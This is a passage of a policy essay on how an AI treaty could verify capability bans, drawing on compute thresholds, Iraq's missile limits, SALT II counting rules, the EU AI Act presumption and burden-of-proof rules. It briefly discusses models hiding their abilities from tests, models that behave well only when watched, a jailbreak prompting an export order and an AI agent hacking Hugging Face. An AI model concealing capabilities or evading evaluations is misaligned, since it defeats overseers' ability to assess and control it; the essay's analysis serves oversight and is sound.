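The fourfold allowance for growth in the earlier example covers the time until the next test. A treaty with a fixed FLOP limit has no later test to correct the limit. If efficiency triples every year, the 20-fold margin is gone after ln 20 / ln 3 ≈ 2.7 years. The table assumes, as before, that tests would find the banned capability at 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty begins.

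| Years after the start | Margin left if the line stays at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Line that would keep the 20-fold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 times | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 6.7 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.2 times | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| 2.7 | None | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 | The line is 1.35 times too high | 1.9 × 10²³ |

The threefold rate is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A discovery of that size would reduce a 20-fold margin to 2.8-fold, perhaps before inspectors learned of it.

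The treaty could lower its compute limit over time, but inspectors would find the lower limits harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect it to become quite difficult. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls threefold each year, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today could be done in the same time with 100 chips in about two years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try. They conclude that a cap on compute can't last without limits on research.

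The default when the parties can't agree on a new limit also matters. In the draft, the head of the technical body may change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. A deadlock therefore restores the old limit, which allows more capable systems every month if progress is steady. A treaty could reverse this by scheduling an annual reduction that takes effect unless both sides agree to suspend it. A state that wanted a suspension would then have to present evidence that progress had slowed.

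### Iraq's missiles and the 600-millimetre rule

The United Nations once enforced a limit on a weapon's performance with a second, stricter limit on something easier to measure. After the Gulf War of 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 forbade Iraq to have ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. As with an AI capability, tests can't establish a missile's maximum range, because one that lands after 140 kilometres might have flown further with more fuel or a lighter warhead. In 1994 Rolf Ekeus, head of the UN inspection commission UNSCOM, wrote to Iraq that its missiles must be less than 600 millimetres in diameter, which inspectors could check with a tape measure.

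Diameter mattered because a wider missile could fly farther and might carry a nuclear warhead. The amount of propellant in a missile of a given length grows with the square of its diameter. According to an analysis by the Washington Institute, a US think tank, a missile 760 millimetres wide can hold 2.3 times as much propellant as one 500 millimetres wide. The missile expert Robert Schmucker, quoted in the analysis, estimated that the wider one could fly nearly twice as far. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, which studies nuclear weapons, Iraq had worked before 1991 on a nuclear warhead that needed a diameter of 800 millimetres, and inspectors judged that Iraq couldn't fit a nuclear warhead to a missile less than 600 millimetres wide. The rule left a margin of 200 millimetres in case Iraq designed a slimmer warhead.

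The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, the Iraqi official Huwaysh approved a diameter of 760 millimetres for a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, in June 2001. The missile was 160 millimetres wider than the 600-millimetre line and 40 millimetres narrower than the old warhead design.

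Hans Blix, who headed UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, reported the change to the Security Council on 27 January 2003. In *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003), he said that Iraq had tested the Al Samoud 2 to 183 kilometres and another missile, the Al Fatah, to 161 kilometres. Iraqi officials had assured him that both would have a final range under 150 kilometres. He said the missiles might be "prima facie cases of proscribed systems" and asked Iraq to stop flying them while experts studied the data.

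Aita wrote in *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, a US government news report from February 2003, that 13 of the Al Samoud 2 missile's 40 flights exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. If every flight had the same chance of exceeding it, inspectors who watched only three flights would have had a 31% chance of seeing all three stay within the limit.

Missile experts from seven countries met in New York in February and used Iraq's own data to assess what the missile could do, regardless of how Iraq planned to use it. Blix told the Council on 14 February that the experts unanimously agreed that both declared variants could exceed 150 kilometres, so Resolution 687 prohibited the missile (*Report by Hans Blix*, 2003). Iraqi officials argued in Baghdad that it fell within the permitted range. According to Blix's March briefing, on the Al-Bab website, they then accepted its destruction,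 which he called the first substantial disarmament in Iraq since the mid-1990s.

The inspectors left before the destruction was finished. According to a joint statement published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2003), 72 missiles had been destroyed by 17 March. In a June speech reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Blix put the number at 50 of the 75 that Iraq had declared as deployed, and said that 98% of the engines were still intact.

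UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) reports that the wider body had room for two engines side by side, which together with longer fuel tanks could have pushed the range further past the limit. The inspectors found no evidence that Iraq was trying this. Iraq may have had an innocent reason for widening the missile. NTI's *Iraq Missile Overview* explains that Iraqi engineers had earlier wanted a wider missile because the narrow one was unstable in flight. The rule caught a real breach of the range limit here, but it would have forbidden the wider body even if the missile had stayed within that limit.

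The question is harder when a missile satisfies the simple rule, as the Al Fatah did. It was 500 millimetres wide and had a stated range of 144 kilometres, but it had flown 161 kilometres in a test. The experts said they needed more data to judge it. The inspectors left before they could get the data, and UNMOVIC never reached a finding.

This example applies only partly to an AI treaty. Experts could calculate a missile's maximum range from its engine, fuel and weight, but nobody can do the equivalent for a model's capabilities. Iraq had also lost a war and was under sanctions, so Ekeus could impose the 600-millimetre rule by letter. Parties to an AI treaty would have to agree to each limit on a substitute and to any later change in it.

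### Whether the margin is worth its price

Critics can fairly call any particular margin arbitrary. Scher and colleagues describe their own numbers as guesses that need more study. The worked example uses a fivefold gap, the bottom of AISI's estimate, and the same calculation with the top of the estimate, 20-fold, gives a margin of 80. But setting no margin is also a guess, that the elicitation gap is zero, and the measurements of software and hacking tasks contradict it. Scher and colleagues add that treaties have long used plain numbers to prevent arguments over wording. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Yearly retests of stored models would gradually replace the guesses with measurements.

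A more serious objection is that the limit also blocks harmless uses, and a larger margin blocks more of them. A 20-fold margin restricts every model within a factor of 20 below the threshold, including those that would never have become dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept some of this loss but would reduce it by letting people keep using existing models and letting the technical body approve exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even for training runs above the cap. A state could describe a general model as a medical one to get an exception, so inspectors would need to see the training data.

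The burden of a wide margin also depends on what the treaty requires when a model crosses the action line. The parties can accept a wide margin if the state only has to allow more thorough tests, since a false alarm then takes some weeks of work, but they will insist on a narrow one if the state has to destroy the weights. The treaty should also say plainly that crossing the action line does not in itself breach the ban. Otherwise, a state that reports honestly will be accused of a breach for doing so.

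A state can also keep practising below the limit. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, an expert panel created by the US Congress, called Iraq's permission to build missiles with ranges up to 150 kilometres an "important loophole", because it kept the research teams and factories working. The commission expected the long-range missile programme to be the easiest of Iraq's weapons programmes to rebuild if inspections weakened. A state that trains models just under a compute cap similarly keeps its engineers, chips and data. Lowering the cap would not remove that advantage. Only rules on chips and research would, and those are the most intrusive parts of the draft by Scher and colleagues.

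Pressure to raise the limit will come mostly from those bound by it. Iraq built a missile up to the permitted range and then beyond it, and Anthropic loosened its own policy while its competitors carried on. A treaty handles this pressure better than a company's promise because rivals accept the same limit, so neither has to keep to it alone. Both could still decide that the limit is a nuisance, and they would have little evidence against raising it, because few people ever see the danger that a well-placed limit guards against. The parties could agree at the start on conditions for raising the limit, such as a fixed number of retests in which the elicitation gap stayed small.

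## Presuming a capability unless it is disproved

A safety margin still depends on measurement, so a model that hides its ability may stay under the action line. A *presumption of capability* starts from something other than a test. A presumption is a legal rule that lets a fact that is easy to check stand in for one that is hard to check. In many legal systems, for example, a court will treat a missing person as dead after a set number of years, often seven, even though nobody has found a body.

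The presumption that a missing person is dead is *rebuttable*, because evidence such as the person's return can overturn it. An *irrebuttable* presumption admits no contrary evidence. In English law a child under ten cannot commit a crime, and a prosecutor may not try to prove that a particular nine-year-old knew what he was doing. In practice, the rule depends on age rather than understanding. A cap on training compute, such as the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, works in much the same way. Outside the listed exceptions, a state may not exceed the cap even if it shows that the resulting model would be harmless.

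The table shows how a margin and the two kinds of presumption would treat the same models if the parties set the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Safety margin | Rebuttable presumption | Irrebuttable presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, tests well below the action line | Free | Restricted until the state rebuts | Restricted |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not yet tested | Undecided | Restricted until the state rebuts | Restricted |
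| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, tests above the action line | Restricted | Free | Free |

Presuming a capability guards against poor tests and hidden ability, but it misses a small model that turns out to be strong. A safety margin catches that model if the tests are good.

### How SALT II counted missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It limited missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which carry several warheads and can send each to a different target. These missiles were hard to identify because their silos may look the same as those of single-warhead missiles. Each side could have at most 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles, counting MIRVed missiles on aircraft, and at most 820 of these could be for land-based intercontinental missiles.

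The counting rule is in Article II and the statements attached to it, reproduced in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979). Once a missile has been flight-tested with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of its type counts as MIRVed, even if the type has also flown with only one. If one side has developed and tested a launcher for MIRVed missiles, every launcher of that type counts as a MIRV launcher, except those used for tests and training. A launcher that holds or fires a MIRVed missile is treated as developed for that purpose, so the rest of its type counts too.

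The parties also agreed to count every intercontinental missile launcher in two areas of the Soviet Union, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. This mattered only if some of those launchers would otherwise not have been counted.

For missiles, this presumption could not be rebutted. The Soviet Union could not take a silo off the list by showing that the missile inside had one warhead. It had to dismantle, destroy or convert the launcher under agreed procedures. For bombers, the parties allowed a kind of rebuttal. An aircraft of a heavy-bomber type did not count if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's work. The Soviet Union promised that, within six months of the treaty's entry into force, it would add such features to 31 Myasishchev aircraft used as tankers.

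The treaty text doesn't explain why it counts by type, but the reason is fairly clear from its reliance on "national technical means", each side's own satellites, radars and listening posts. A rival could watch a flight test from outside the country. To learn what a particular missile carried, it would have had to send inspectors to open the missile, which would have exposed warhead designs. The finding would also have held only until a crew changed the warheads. MIRV verification had been a problem for some time, and a US paper attached to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed it as unresolved.

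Counting by type does not measure what a missile actually carries. The Americans had tested their Minuteman III with seven re-entry vehicles but never deployed it with more than three. Negotiators still kept the principle in the later *START Treaty* (US State Department), which counts a new type of missile as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which it has flown. The United States never ratified SALT II, but Presidents Carter and Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website.

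An AI treaty could borrow the rule for copies. If testers got one copy of a model to show a banned capability, every other copy would count as having it, and so would every version the state could produce within the treaty's cap on further training. Inspectors would not have to test each one.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. No general would rely on MIRVs that had never flown, so a state had to test them visibly before they were of any use. A state can test a model's abilities privately in a data centre, or put off testing altogether. An AI treaty therefore needs to rely on a fact that exists before any test, and training compute is the obvious candidate. But a high FLOP count only makes a capability more likely, whereas a flight test proves that a missile type can carry MIRVs. Mistakes would also matter more under an outright ban, because the state would have to give up any model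 wrongly presumed to have the capability. SALT II set a quota, so a silo wrongly counted as holding MIRVs only used up one of the state's 1,200 places.

### The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bases a presumption of capability on training compute. Article 51 creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs to the class if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Benchmarks and other technical tools can establish whether a model has these capabilities, but under Article 51(2) it is presumed to have them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

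The procedure is in the European Commission's *Article 52*, on its online edition of the Act, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads it:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts.
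2. With the notice, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk.
3. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.
4. If the Commission means to reject them, it first sends a draft decision so that the provider can respond. It gives reasons whichever way it decides.
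5. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider hears. The provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details of the model's size, data and training methods. Safeguards don't count towards rebutting the presumption, because the Commission considers a dangerous model dangerous even with good safeguards. In its view, safeguards belong in the provider's plan for managing the model.

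The basic fact is easier to check than a capability, though it is still an estimate. For many language models the Commission accepts the approximation

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 1.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Such estimates may be off by 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith may have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

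The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This covers the case in the last row of the table above. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

The Commission has had little time to apply any of this. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but its enforcement powers began only a year later, and providers of models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted an official who wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. In late August 2026 the Commission sent requests for information to companies, some of them Chinese. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an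 October news report, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, none of which it had named. The requests do not imply a breach. They concern safety and security measures rather than the classification of a particular model, so they don't show how strictly the Commission will read "manifestly".

### Developers who could not rule a capability out

Some AI companies already presume that a model has a capability when their tests are inconclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

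In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safety standard to Claude Opus 4 without having concluded that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, because it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI took the same approach to biological risk with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer.

The best later evidence on models of that generation is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence, against about 7% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result suggests that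 the models of 2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but it does not show that the two companies were wrong to be careful.

For hacking, the precaution looks better. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability, the first model it had treated that way, and called the decision precautionary. In July, as Soares reports, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's models therefore had a serious hacking ability within about five months of the decision, whether or not GPT-5.3-Codex had it.

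The question was settled fastest for GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level above High, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have spent those weeks working on a Critical model under rules meant for a less dangerous one.

These cases are a poor guide to how often such precautions are right. Later evidence can confirm that a model was dangerous, as it did with Astra, but showing that a model was harmless remains as hard as it was with the original test. False alarms are therefore likely to remain unresolved. The companies could also take the precaution without great sacrifice, because a company that classifies its model as dangerous can usually go on selling it with extra safeguards. A state that classified its model the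 same way under a ban would have to give it up.

### A right to rebut that nobody can use

If no test can prove that a capability is absent, a state may have a legal right to rebut the presumption but no way to do so, depending on the standard of proof. Testing can never meet a standard of certainty, and a lower standard can also be out of reach. Suppose the state has to bring the probability of the banned capability below 5%, and inspectors start from the earlier illustrative figure of 30%. A clean result from a test with 80% sensitivity still leaves a probability of 7.9%. The state would need a test with a sensitivity of about 88%, and nobody can yet show that a test is that sensitive when a model may be hiding its ability.

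The parties could relax the standard to 10%, which the 80% test would meet. They would then accept that up to one in ten of the models they clear may have the capability, which is a lot for a capability such as helping someone start a pandemic.

They could also admit evidence that changes the starting estimate. If evidence about how the state built the model justifies starting at 2% instead of 30%, the same clean result from the 80% test brings the probability down to 0.4%. A clean result lowers the odds by the same factor in both cases, so the final probability depends mostly on the starting estimate. A workable rebuttal therefore has to rest mainly on how the state built the model, with the tests as support.

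The EU has an easier task because what it presumes about a model is relative to other models. To rebut the presumption, a provider has to show that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission does not treat their level as fixed. As the leading models improve, a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP falls behind them, so its provider's case gets stronger even if the model doesn't change. A treaty ban on models that can guide someone through making a pathogen works differently, because a model either can do this or cannot, however capable other models are. The state's case that its model lacks the capability weakens over time, since new methods may draw more out of the same model.

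### What could count as rebuttal

Narrow training data is the most convincing ground for rebutting the presumption. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained only to play chess, which is not a general-purpose model even though its training used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the compute that normally indicates one. Testers need not worry much about finding the right prompt for such a model, because it can only output chess moves. The ground is weaker for a general language model whose developer has removed dangerous texts from its training data. The model may have learned the underlying science from other texts, and a little further training on the missing ones might restore the rest. In both cases, inspectors need records of the training data that the state could not have edited afterwards.

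A model's small size can also count as evidence that it lacks a capability, even if its training used a lot of compute. In the Commission's examples, a language model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the roughly 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. A state could argue that a small model crossed the compute threshold only through long, repetitive training and is too small to have the banned capability. Inspectors should accept this argument only if models of that size have failed under strong elicitation, and only for a limited period, since small models keep improving.

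A state might also show that its model is weaker than one the inspectors have already cleared. But "weaker" is another claim about what a model cannot do, and a low score may only mean that the state did not try hard to draw out the model's abilities. The argument is sounder when it is based on how the two models were made. An earlier checkpoint of a cleared model, or a smaller model trained by the same recipe on part of the same data, is unlikely to have a skill that the cleared one lacks. The inspectors also need strong grounds for having cleared the first model. A model whose weights have been public for years is a good candidate, because thousands of people have tried to draw out its abilities, with more combined effort than any inspection team could make.

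A state can't rebut the presumption that its model has a banned capability by showing that other people's models have it too. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a scale that Anthropic has proposed for rating *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool could produce an equivalent result in similar conditions. That is a sensible way to measure added harm, but it doesn't show that a model lacks the capability.

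Governments have already differed on whether safeguards should count. In June 2026 a US export-control order suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. According to *Restricting the Model*, the order followed a jailbreak that consisted mainly of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, with conditions, after its own researchers had judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Counting safeguards suits a company selling access to a model, but the EU's position fits a treaty better because a state that holds the weights can remove the safeguards whenever it likes.

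### Three models that strain the rule

The first is a small model made by *distillation*, which is training on the outputs of a larger "parent" model. The European Commission counts the compute spent on generating the training text towards the small model's total, unless the text is public, but not the compute that went into the parent. Suppose a parent with a trillion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, generates 2 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student about 4 × 10²³, so the student's total is less than half the threshold. The parent's provider has to notify the Commission, but the student's does not, even if the student has learned the parent's most dangerous skill.

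A treaty could close this gap by borrowing from SALT II and counting the student as the same type as its parent. This rule would also cover a student that had learned only to translate, so the state should be able to rebut the presumption by handing over the student's training text, which inspectors could search far more easily than the parent's full training data. This is probably the best use of a rebuttable presumption, since the evidence exists and the state holds it.

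The second is a narrow scientific model, such as one trained only on the genomes of viruses. It could use far less training compute than a chatbot and be unable to hold a conversation, yet design a more dangerous virus. At 10²⁴ FLOP it would be below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It might not even count as a general-purpose model, since the Commission's examples of models out of scope include narrow ones for weather and physical systems. Narrow training data rebuts a presumption of capability only for skills outside the data's subject, and is a reason to suspect skills within it. The parties would need a separate trigger for such models, based on their training data and set at a much lower compute level.

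The third is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new model, and responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the new one is too. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most adaptations will stay below this threshold, and the guidelines describe the threshold as mainly intended for the future.

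The one-third line can miss a series of changes that together add a lot of compute. Suppose a model starts at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and five developers in turn each add 30% to the version they receive. The fifth version has used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is over the threshold for systemic risk, although no developer has added as much as a third. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and could still look at how much the model had changed. The line can also miss changes that use almost no compute. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a hidden skill with a single worked answer.

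A treaty could carry the presumption over to every modified version of a model by treating them all as the same type as the original. If someone then drew the banned capability out of one version, with no more further training than the treaty's definition of a capability allows, the original would count as having had it all along. The state that released the weights could not recall the copies. A treaty should therefore require the state to rebut the presumption before it publishes the weights, and to meet a higher standard than for a model it keeps, because its evidence has to hold up against attempts by anyone who might download the model.

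## Requiring the declaring state to prove absence

A presumption puts the burden on a state only after someone has established a fact such as a model's training compute. A treaty could go further and make the declaring state prove its case for every model it reports, suspicious or not. "Burden of proof" covers three separate rules, and a treaty can adopt one without the others.

### Three rules under one name

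The party with the *duty to produce evidence* must put evidence before the judges. The party with the *duty to persuade* loses if the judges are still undecided after seeing all the evidence. The *standard of proof* is how sure the judges must be for that party to win.

American employment law separates the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. Once an employee has made an initial case of discrimination, the employer must produce evidence of a legitimate reason for its decision. The employer need not convince the court that this was the true reason, because the US Supreme Court held in 1981 that the duty to persuade stays with the employee throughout. A treaty could similarly require the declaring state to hand over its test records and training logs while leaving the accuser to persuade the judges.

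The table shows when the duty to persuade matters. It uses the earlier starting probability of 30% and a 95% standard of proof for whichever side has that duty.

| Evidence about the model | Probability that it has the capability | If the accuser must persuade | If the declaring state must persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did the banned task in front of inspectors | Close to 100% | Restricted | Restricted |
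| Clean test with 80% sensitivity, plus records of its construction that cut the starting probability to 2% | 0.4% | Free | Free |
| The same clean test alone | 7.9% | Free | Restricted |

The two rules give different results only in the last row, where the accuser cannot show a 95% probability that the capability is present and the state can show only a 92.1% probability that it is absent. With no more evidence available, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof, even though nobody has tested carelessly or lied.

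If the standard of proof is q, the outcome depends on which side has the duty to persuade whenever the probability lies between 1 − q and q. At 95%, that range runs from 5% to 95%. If the judges need only find one side's claim more likely than the other's, as in most civil lawsuits, the duty matters only at exactly 50%, and the model in the last row is cleared whichever side has it. A state that accepts the duty in return for a low standard therefore concedes very little.

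The available evidence usually can't settle whether an AI system has a particular capability. When a test doesn't find the capability, the probability that the system has it rarely falls below 5%. Two governments may also disagree about that probability, because nobody has measured the sensitivity of most tests.

### The argument for the shift, and what stands against it

The argument for making the declaring state prove absence has four premises:

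1. The declaring state knows its model better than anyone else.
2. It can test the model most cheaply.
3. Without the burden, it gains by testing badly.
4. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model does more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one.

The first two reasons support only a duty to produce evidence. A treaty can require a state to hand over what it knows and pay for the tests without ruling against it whenever the evidence is inconclusive. The duty to persuade depends on the other two reasons.

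The declaring state holds the training data, the logs and the record of failed experiments, and it employs the engineers. A similar problem arises in patent disputes, where the owner of a patented manufacturing process usually can't find out which process a competitor uses in its factory. One remedy is to make the competitor prove that its process is different.

A state may have to reveal secrets to prove its case, a problem that Harack, Trager and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol partly because inspectors would have had to collect information about civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets. A state that has the burden of proof loses its model if it stays silent, even to protect a military secret unrelated to the treaty, whereas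 it could keep the model if the accuser had the burden. As a way around this, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where agreed programs could check sensitive material without exposing it. They think governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort.

**Unequal testing capacity.** The declaring state already has the weights on its own computers, and its staff know which prompts and tools suit the model. Inspectors would need weeks to learn this. Testing is therefore easier for the state than for inspectors, but only if the state has a strong laboratory. A government with one computing centre and a few dozen researchers might own a harmless model and be unable to test it thoroughly enough to prove that. A major power could hire hundreds of testers, and it could also write the most convincing case for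 a dangerous model. The treaty body could reduce this unfairness by testing models for states that ask and by exempting models too small to matter.

Requiring a state to prove absence can give it a reason to choose the better test. Suppose a state does not know whether its model has the banned capability, and the starting probability is again 30%. A test with 30% sensitivity will come back clean 91% of the time, and a test with 80% sensitivity 76% of the time. If the accuser must prove presence, any clean result clears the model, so the state improves its chances by 15 percentage points by choosing the worse test. If the state must instead show that absence is at least 90% likely, a clean result from the weak test is not enough, because it leaves a 23% probability of the capability. A clean result from the strong test meets the standard, so that test still clears the model 76% of the time.

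Requiring the declaring state to prove absence works only if some test is good enough to meet the standard. If no test can meet it, the state fails however well it tests and has no reason to spend money on testing. Lawyers call a demand for proof that nobody can give *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof. A state that already knows its model is dangerous has an incentive to find a test that looks strong but isn't. Shifting the burden of proof therefore does not remove the need for an elicitation standard.

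Harack and colleagues note that a state may need a great deal of evidence of several kinds to show that it lacks an AI capability. They list three ways inspectors deal with claims of absence. Inspectors start from declared sites and objects, about which a state can prove definite things. They look for omissions and contradictions in the declarations. They also account for the use of a limited resource such as computing power, as Scher and Thiergart propose to do with chips' working hours.

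The third is the most useful against secret training runs, but it needs very complete accounts. Suppose a state has 100,000 advanced chips and can account for 97% of their working time over a year. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, the chips could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in the other 3%, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Even perfect accounts would not show what a better prompt would draw out of a declared model.

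**Harm from errors and sovereignty.** Clearing a model that helps someone start a pandemic could do far more harm than banning a useful one. This argument is strong for weapons that can kill millions and weaker for capabilities such as writing persuasive propaganda. But a state that gives up a harmless model bears most of that loss itself, while everyone shares the harm from a dangerous model that inspectors cleared. The treaty needs that state's signature, and governments are used to the rule that the accuser proves the charge. Reciprocity helps, since each party receives the same proof about its rivals' models, but the bargain is still unequal because the few countries that train the largest models would have to do most of the proving.

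### Proof of safety or proof of danger

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) argued for shifting the burden of proof within countries and then internationally. He criticized the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. Under these policies, he said, a company may keep building larger models until auditors show that one is dangerous, so a model counts as safe "until proven otherwise". He proposed banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP outside a single international laboratory. He would also set a lower "danger threshold", above which a developer would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low.

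Miotti concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety", and he offers only illustrative criteria, such as evidence that getting past a model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. He expects companies to look for new methods and would refuse permission to those that find none. Until somebody finds one, his rule in effect bans everything above the danger threshold. If negotiators intend such a ban, the treaty should state it openly, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Otherwise, a state that spends a year assembling evidence nobody could accept will reasonably feel cheated.

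The same idea appeared in a bill proposed in California in 2024. Under the bill, as quoted in *Safety Cases* (2024), developers would make a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". The bill never became law.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes numerical thresholds for this duty. Its model is nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. For biological weapons made with AI, it suggests a maximum risk of 1 in 100,000, purely as an illustration. That figure is a probability of harm. If a treaty applied it to the probability that a model has the capability, a model that started at 30% would have to show no sign of the capability in seven tests with 80% sensitivity, and no two of the tests could share a blind spot. Reactor designers can estimate such small probabilities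 because they can study how often pumps and valves fail, but testers have no comparable record of how often capability tests fail.

Wasil and colleagues would therefore accept evidence about a model's internal workings and its training, as well as test results. To check whether tools for reading a model's internals can be trusted, they suggest giving investigators a set of models that behave identically and asking them to pick out those that follow instructions only when they appear to be watched. This check is relevant because behaviour alone can't set an upper limit on what a model can do. In 2024, however, they found no example of research on model internals that would meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

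In *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Luca Righetti argues that researchers should spend less time proving that today's models are safe and more time working out how to recognise a dangerous one. Because restrictions are costly, he argues, the evidence for them has to convince sceptics. His "gold standard" is a randomised trial in which people without expertise try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. He wants experts and officials to agree beforehand on tests hard enough that passing them would justify action, but he leaves open whether the alarming success rate should be 5% or 50%.

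The 2025 trial with 153 novices was a smaller version of this idea. Its result was inconclusive, so the models would remain unrestricted if the accuser had the burden of proof, but not if the developer did.

Righetti also warns that waiting for convincing proof is dangerous, because models may soon match experts on every existing test while many officials still find the evidence too thin to act on. A treaty could combine the two positions. The declaring state would carry the burden of proof, and once the parties had agreed on a hard trial, it could meet that burden with a clean result from a trial large enough to detect a moderate effect.

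Article VII of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in the version with an international agency, shifts the burden of proof about chip use to the declaring state. The agency monitors how declared data centres use their chips, with inspectors, cameras, power measurements and other tools. If it concludes that these methods can't give "sufficient assurance" that the chips are not doing forbidden work, the state must switch them off, whether or not the agency can show that anybody broke the rules. The agency then keeps checking that they stay off.

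The rule is attractive because switching chips off is reversible, and checking whether a chip is running is far easier than checking what it is computing. For models, the nearest equivalent would be to lock the weights away under joint seal until the case is decided, which a state would accept more readily than destroying them. But a state can lose the use of its chips because the agency's methods are poor. The draft at least has the agency lead research into better methods, with support from the parties.

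### Dumping at sea

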